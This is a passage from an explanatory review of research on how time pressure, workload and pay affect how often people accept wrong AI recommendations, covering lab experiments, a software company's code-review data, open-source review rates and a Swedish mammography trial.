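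Accuracy was 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. On images where people outperform the AI, which is where the targeted bonus should help, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. Holstein and colleagues report that these differences are highly significant, but their calculations do not support this. With 60 people per group, an overall effect as small as the targeted bonus had (0.09 standard deviations) would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, when significance requires about 2. They report 5.04, so their weighting probably made the sample look much larger than it was. The fall in acceptance is large enough to remain significant without this problem, but the gains in accuracy may be due to chance.

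People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, completing an average of 23.6 images, compared with 25.4 without a bonus and 26.9 with the fixed one. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 16 right answers in five minutes without a bonus, 17 with the fixed bonus, and 15 or 16 with the targeted one, depending on the averaging method. The targeted bonus would therefore not have helped an employer who wanted more right answers.

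The experiment shows that pay can change how often people accept an AI's answer when they have only about ten seconds per case. Because every group had the same five minutes, it cannot show whether a bonus offsets the effect of a shorter time limit.

### Errors caught per extra minute

Some of these experiments report enough data to estimate the effect of an extra minute of work. The table also includes the longer viewing time that Rastogi and colleagues tested, for comparison. It leaves out confidence-based time allocation, which moves time between cases without adding any, and experiments that had no usable measure of time or accepted errors.

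| Task and change | Time pressure | Extra seconds per case | Extra AI errors rejected per extra minute | Extra right answers or points per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student predictions: 25 seconds instead of 10 | Fixed time per case | 15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Meals: three forcing designs combined | None | Up to 30 | 0.08 or more | 0.02 or more |
| Alien puzzles: answer-first display | Visible timers | 14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
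| Hard alien puzzles, heavy reliers only: answer-first display | Visible timers | About 23 | Not reported | 0.39 |
| Distorted images: targeted bonus | Five minutes for the batch | About 1 | Not reported | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The targeted bonus has the highest rate mainly because it added only about one second. That is an estimate from the number of images people completed, which assumes everyone used the full five minutes. The gain in accuracy may also be due to chance, so this rate is the least reliable figure in the table.

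The rates also depend on how often the AI was wrong. It gave a flawed recommendation on 40% of the alien puzzles. If it had been wrong on only 5%, the answer-first display would have led people to reject about 0.03 extra errors per minute, or one every half-hour.

Checking takes time that people could use for other cases. With the AI-first display and timers, people earned about 1.1 points per minute by moving on to new puzzles, while the answer-first display gained them only 0.09 points per extra minute. The targeted bonus has the same problem, because people without a bonus gave about 3.3 right answers per minute.

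Even heavy reliers working on hard puzzles would often earn more points by using the AI-first display and solving more puzzles. On 60 hard puzzles, the answer-first display would take them about 23 minutes longer than the AI-first display and earn them nine more points. In those 23 minutes, they could solve another 32 puzzles with the AI-first display and earn about 18 points. The answer-first display is better for them if there are no more puzzles to solve, or if a wrong answer does enough harm to outweigh the points they would miss.

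## Whether the results carry over to real workplaces

People who use an AI at work usually have many cases to finish, without a ten-second countdown on each one. They may also work for hours at a stretch, know the job well, need other documents to check an answer, and use a more accurate AI than the experiments used. Some of these differences probably weaken the effect of time pressure, and others may strengthen it. The most direct workplace evidence comes from code review at a software company, where the load on each reviewer doubled in about a year. Reviewers commented on a much smaller share of the code, but nobody knows how many more errors they let through.

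### Caseloads instead of countdowns

According to Hua and colleagues, passport officers have targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. Participants in their face-matching experiment saw each pair of photographs for 2 to 10 seconds. The gap is smaller than it looks, because people without a time limit typically take only 5 or 6 seconds to match two faces, and officers have other things to do in that time.

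The more important difference is that an officer can move time between travellers. Suppose she has an hour for 60 people, and 55 of them take 45 seconds each. That leaves 225 seconds for each of the other five. A strict limit of 60 seconds per traveller would rule out checks that long, although it allows the same average time.

On the other hand, time she spends on one traveller is time she can't spend on another, even in easy cases. In Lieder and colleagues' model of anchoring, a penalty for each second makes people stop adjusting earlier, whereas a deadline affects only those who would have gone past it. A quota could therefore reduce checking even in cases that no reasonable deadline would affect.

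Hua and colleagues cite research in which an overall time budget harmed performance more than a limit on each trial, and they suggest that such budgets are closer to many real jobs. Some of the experiments on AI advice used a budget. Swaroop and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to solve as many alien puzzles as they could, and Holstein and colleagues gave them five minutes for up to 30 photographs. But the groups in each experiment had the same budget, so the results don't show what happens when a manager assigns more cases.

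### Tasks that last for hours

In *Offloading Score*, freelance developers had either one hour or four for a programming task. The score in the title is the share of work steps that a person saved by using AI:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here n is the number of steps the person took, and m is the number an average person would have needed without AI. A language model, GPT-5.2, estimated m from recordings of the developers' screens and keystrokes.

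The average score was 0.451 with a one-hour limit and 0.308 with a four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers took an average of 150 steps with one hour and 176 with four. Judging by the scores, the same work would have taken roughly 273 and 254 steps without AI. The two groups therefore seem to have done about the same amount of work, but the one-hour group left more of it to the AI.

Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They rejected it in 15.6% of interactions, compared with 22.8%.

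This result extends the usual direction of the laboratory findings from seconds to hours, but it concerns how much developers delegated to the AI. The researchers did not count how many of the AI's mistakes each group accepted, and a developer who has one hour instead of four has a good reason to delegate more. Some simpler measures did not clearly differ between the groups. The share of AI-written code was 15.2% under the short limit and 5.2% under the long one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.072), and developers in both groups rated their mental workload about the same.

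If delegation had replaced checking, developers who delegated more should have understood their own programs less well. The researchers tested this with ten questions about how each program worked. The correlation between delegation and understanding was only −0.145, too weak to distinguish from zero with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.44 when they left out the roughly 30% of participants who had delegated a lot and still understood their programs, but leaving out people who don't fit a pattern will strengthen almost any correlation. Several of those people had used the AI to learn how to build features they couldn't have built alone, which doesn't suggest that they failed to check its work.

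### Long runs of similar cases

Most of the shorter experiments gave people dozens of similar cases in a row. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this format makes people careless. The 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography and was wrong once in every block of five biographies. Some participants read all 50 in one session, while others had ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

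People accepted more errors as the series went on. Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points between the first and the last, but it fell slightly among people who had short sessions and saw no explanations of the AI's predictions. The blocks came in random order, so harder cases at the end can't explain the rise.

Over the single session, the estimated time per biography fell from 24 seconds to about 10. By the end, people were working as fast as those with the shortest time limit in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, although they had no time limit themselves. Some of this speedup must have come from practice, but practice alone should not have made them accept more errors.

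Short sessions did not clearly help. People who had them accepted more errors, but the difference between individuals in the two formats was not significant (p = 0.21). The comparison is a poor test of fatigue, because participants complained about the number of sessions and many may have read the biographies on their phones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether long series cause overreliance or people come to trust an AI more as they use it.

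If long series of cases do make people accept more of an AI's errors, the experiments may exaggerate how many errors people accept in jobs where they consult an AI only occasionally. A doctor who asks about one patient in the morning and another after lunch has little chance to fall into a rhythm. But passport checks, luggage screening and mammogram reading involve long runs of similar cases, so the laboratory format suits them well.

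A long series of cases is also unlikely to explain the difference between short and long time limits, since both groups usually work through the same number. It could hide part of that difference if people with plenty of time speed up on their own and become more like the people in a hurry, much as Swaroop and colleagues' participants did after a shift with timers.

### Experts who are not in a hurry

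Many of the time-pressure experiments recruited students or online workers, and professionals might be harder to mislead. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps, but that wrong AI recommendations still often mislead experienced readers, even without a countdown.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 27 radiologists in that study first read ten mammograms with suggestions that were always right, which gave them a reason to trust the supposed AI. They then read another 40, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion.

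| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The differences overstate the harm from the suggestions, because some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read correctly without help. Readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of AI systems in clinical use. Still, giving a hospital's radiologists more time per scan probably won't be enough on its own to make them catch most of the AI's errors.

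The figures also suggest that very experienced readers have the most to lose under a deadline. Inexperienced readers were right on only a fifth of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, so haste could not make them much worse. Very experienced readers were right on almost half. If they did this by examining the image closely, a deadline might remove much of their advantage, but the study did not test that.

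Training may not solve the problem either. The same review describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions on three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given only unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

An AI can also mislead experts by failing to mark a problem. In another experiment from the review, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers when they worked alone, but only 39% with an AI that failed to mark those cancers. Unlike a missing mark, the explicit wrong answers in most of the countdown experiments give people something to disagree with. When a mark is missing, a hurried reader may have even less reason to keep searching.

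### Checks that take minutes

In most of the experiments, everything people needed to check a recommendation was on the screen, but a doctor who doubts a recommendation may have to search the medical literature. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such searching helps when time is short.

The 109 participants were 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses. They answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, then answered them again with a search engine for medical articles. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement therapy. Each search had a limit of three, six or nine minutes, with a countdown on the screen. After each question, participants rated whether they had enough time.

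| Time pressure, as participants rated it | Right before searching | Right after searching | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

Searching added nearly three times as much accuracy under low pressure as under high pressure. Hurried participants were also more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one after searching, so a rushed check sometimes did harm. (The abstract gives gains of 6% and 32%, which do not match the counts in the article.)

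The ratings of time pressure exaggerate the effect of time to some degree, because a person who can't find the answer to a hard question is likely to report needing longer, whatever the limit was. Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned the limits at random, so comparing answers given under the three-minute and nine-minute limits would avoid this problem, but their main results group the answers by how much pressure people felt.

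This experiment had no AI recommendation, and only 24 of the participants were practising clinicians. It is useful here because it indicates how long a realistic check takes. The researchers chose six minutes as the middle time limit because clinicians in earlier research took about that long to answer such a question with a search. They also cite a survey that found primary care consultations averaged less than five minutes in 18 countries with about half of the world's population.

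A doctor in one of those countries who receives an AI recommendation usually has no time for a six-minute search. She can accept it or overrule it from memory, and 30 more seconds with the patient would not change this. A little extra time may therefore help less at work than in an experiment where people can finish a check in seconds. A tool that finds the relevant passage quickly might help more than a slightly longer appointment.

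### AI that is more accurate than its user

The AI in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments was weak, so people had many errors to catch and little to gain by deferring to it. Many current systems are far better, and some outperform the people they are supposed to help.

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of an AI system for diagnosis. The system decides what to ask about the patient, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and internet search and 22% for physicians without them. On emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians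 47%.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI because the physicians were generalists, and hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was also a simulation and did not measure what happens to patients. The physicians worked without the AI, so the study has no data on how they would have used its advice.

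But by these figures, how much haste harms accuracy depends on the AI. Suppose a doctor follows this system on half of the hard cases, picked at random, and diagnoses the rest herself with references. She will be right about 60% of the time. If she is then too rushed to use references, her accuracy falls to about 53%. But if haste also leads her to follow the system on 70% of cases, her accuracy is about 65%, higher than before she was rushed. The usual measure would count her as more overreliant because she accepts more of the system's errors, even though she makes more correct diagnoses overall.

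People may defer too little to an AI that is better than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Time pressure might have improved these physicians' scores if it had made them follow the model more often.

More accurate AI also gives people fewer wrong answers to accept. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, acceptance of flawed answers rose by 18 percentage points, which added about seven accepted errors per 100 puzzles. If an AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same rise adds about one accepted error per 550 cases. Whether that matters depends on how much harm one error does.

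The errors that remain are probably harder to spot, because developers can presumably find and remove the glaring ones first. Users would then be left to catch mostly the kind that extra time did not reveal in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment.

None of this applies to a workplace with a bad AI, and some workplaces have one without knowing it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A nurse or doctor sees one alert at a time and can't easily work out such rates from experience. Haste will do harm on average if it makes staff trust a system like this more.

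### Code review when the workload doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes take effect.

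The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI tools were writing about 90% of them. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
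| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% of the total, and because the total about tripled, their number grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful reading and approved most of the additional work without reading it carefully.

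This pattern would fit a heavier caseload reducing checking, but other things changed too. AI reviewers spread through the company in the same months, and a person who approves a change without comment may have read the AI's review and found nothing to add. Near the end, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was a policy decision. He and colleagues describe these trends but don't estimate how much the workload contributed to them.

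There is also little sign that reviewers were more lenient towards AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to receive a human review as the others. The AI-written changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. Checking seems to have declined for all code, which fits a shortage of time better than anchoring on the AI.

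### Why reverts miss many errors

Developers can undo a faulty change with a new pull request called a revert. If reviewers had let many more errors through, one might expect reverts to make up a larger share of pull requests, but their share fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they warn that it does not rule out other harms.

The main weakness of reverts as a measure is that they miss errors nobody notices. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 serious errors. Reviewers catch 25, and users and colleagues later notice ten of the rest, which developers then revert. Now suppose hurried reviewers catch only ten errors, so 40 get through, but people also read less of the code afterwards and again notice only ten. The revert rate is 1% in both cases, although 60% more errors reached users in the second.

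Developers can also repair an error with a new change and leave the original in place. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old errors or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. But this check covers only fixes by the same author, and some errors take months to appear.

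Reverts are also a poor measure of code that works but is hard to maintain, and of security flaws that nobody has found yet. A better measure would be a second, unhurried review of a random sample of approved changes, by people who don't know who or what wrote them. If the share of faulty changes in that sample rose with the original reviewers' workload, the link between workload and accepted errors would be much clearer.

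### Review in open-source AI projects

A second dataset suggests that the number of changes matters more than whether an AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, the same share as before AI agents were in use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower.

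The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific people account for it. The rate was lowest for what the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Other people reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024.

Those contributors already received less review than others before AI agents were common, perhaps because colleagues trusted them. The later fall in review still fits the idea that work gets less review when one person produces more than others can read. As at the software company, though, the data show that reviews were missing but not how many errors got through.

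### Field evidence beyond software

In one large medical trial, radiologists did much less checking with no apparent loss in cancer detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial, Sweden's MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that radiologists missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

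The trial is good evidence that a well-designed process with an accurate AI can safely use less human time. It does not show what would happen if a hospital used the saved time to give each radiologist twice as many scans per hour.

The table sets the main laboratory findings against what these workplace studies measured.

| Laboratory finding | Workplace evidence |
|---|---|
| People with less time hand over more work or check less | Some support from code review, where AI reviewers arrived at the same time |
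| People with less time accept more wrong AI answers | No direct count of accepted errors; reverts did not rise |
| AI support makes up for some of the accuracy that haste costs | Indirect support from MASAI, which reduced total reading but did not hurry individual readers |
| Less time to revise an answer makes people follow the AI less | Not measured |
| Hurried habits continue after the pressure ends | Not measured |
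| People catch more errors with extra time and a label showing the AI's confidence | Not measured |

A company that handles insurance claims or moderates online content could fill some of these gaps, because it can vary the workload and knows which AI recommendation each employee saw. It could plant wrong recommendations on cases with known answers, lower the quota on randomly chosen days, and count how many planted errors employees accept. It would have to make sure that no planted error affects a customer.

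With 100 planted errors on normal days and 100 on days with a lower quota, the company would probably detect a difference as large as the 18 points in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. To detect a five-point difference reliably, it would need about 1,600 errors under each quota. If it relied on natural errors instead and its AI were wrong on 1% of cases, it would have to check the right answer to about 160,000 cases under each quota to find that many.
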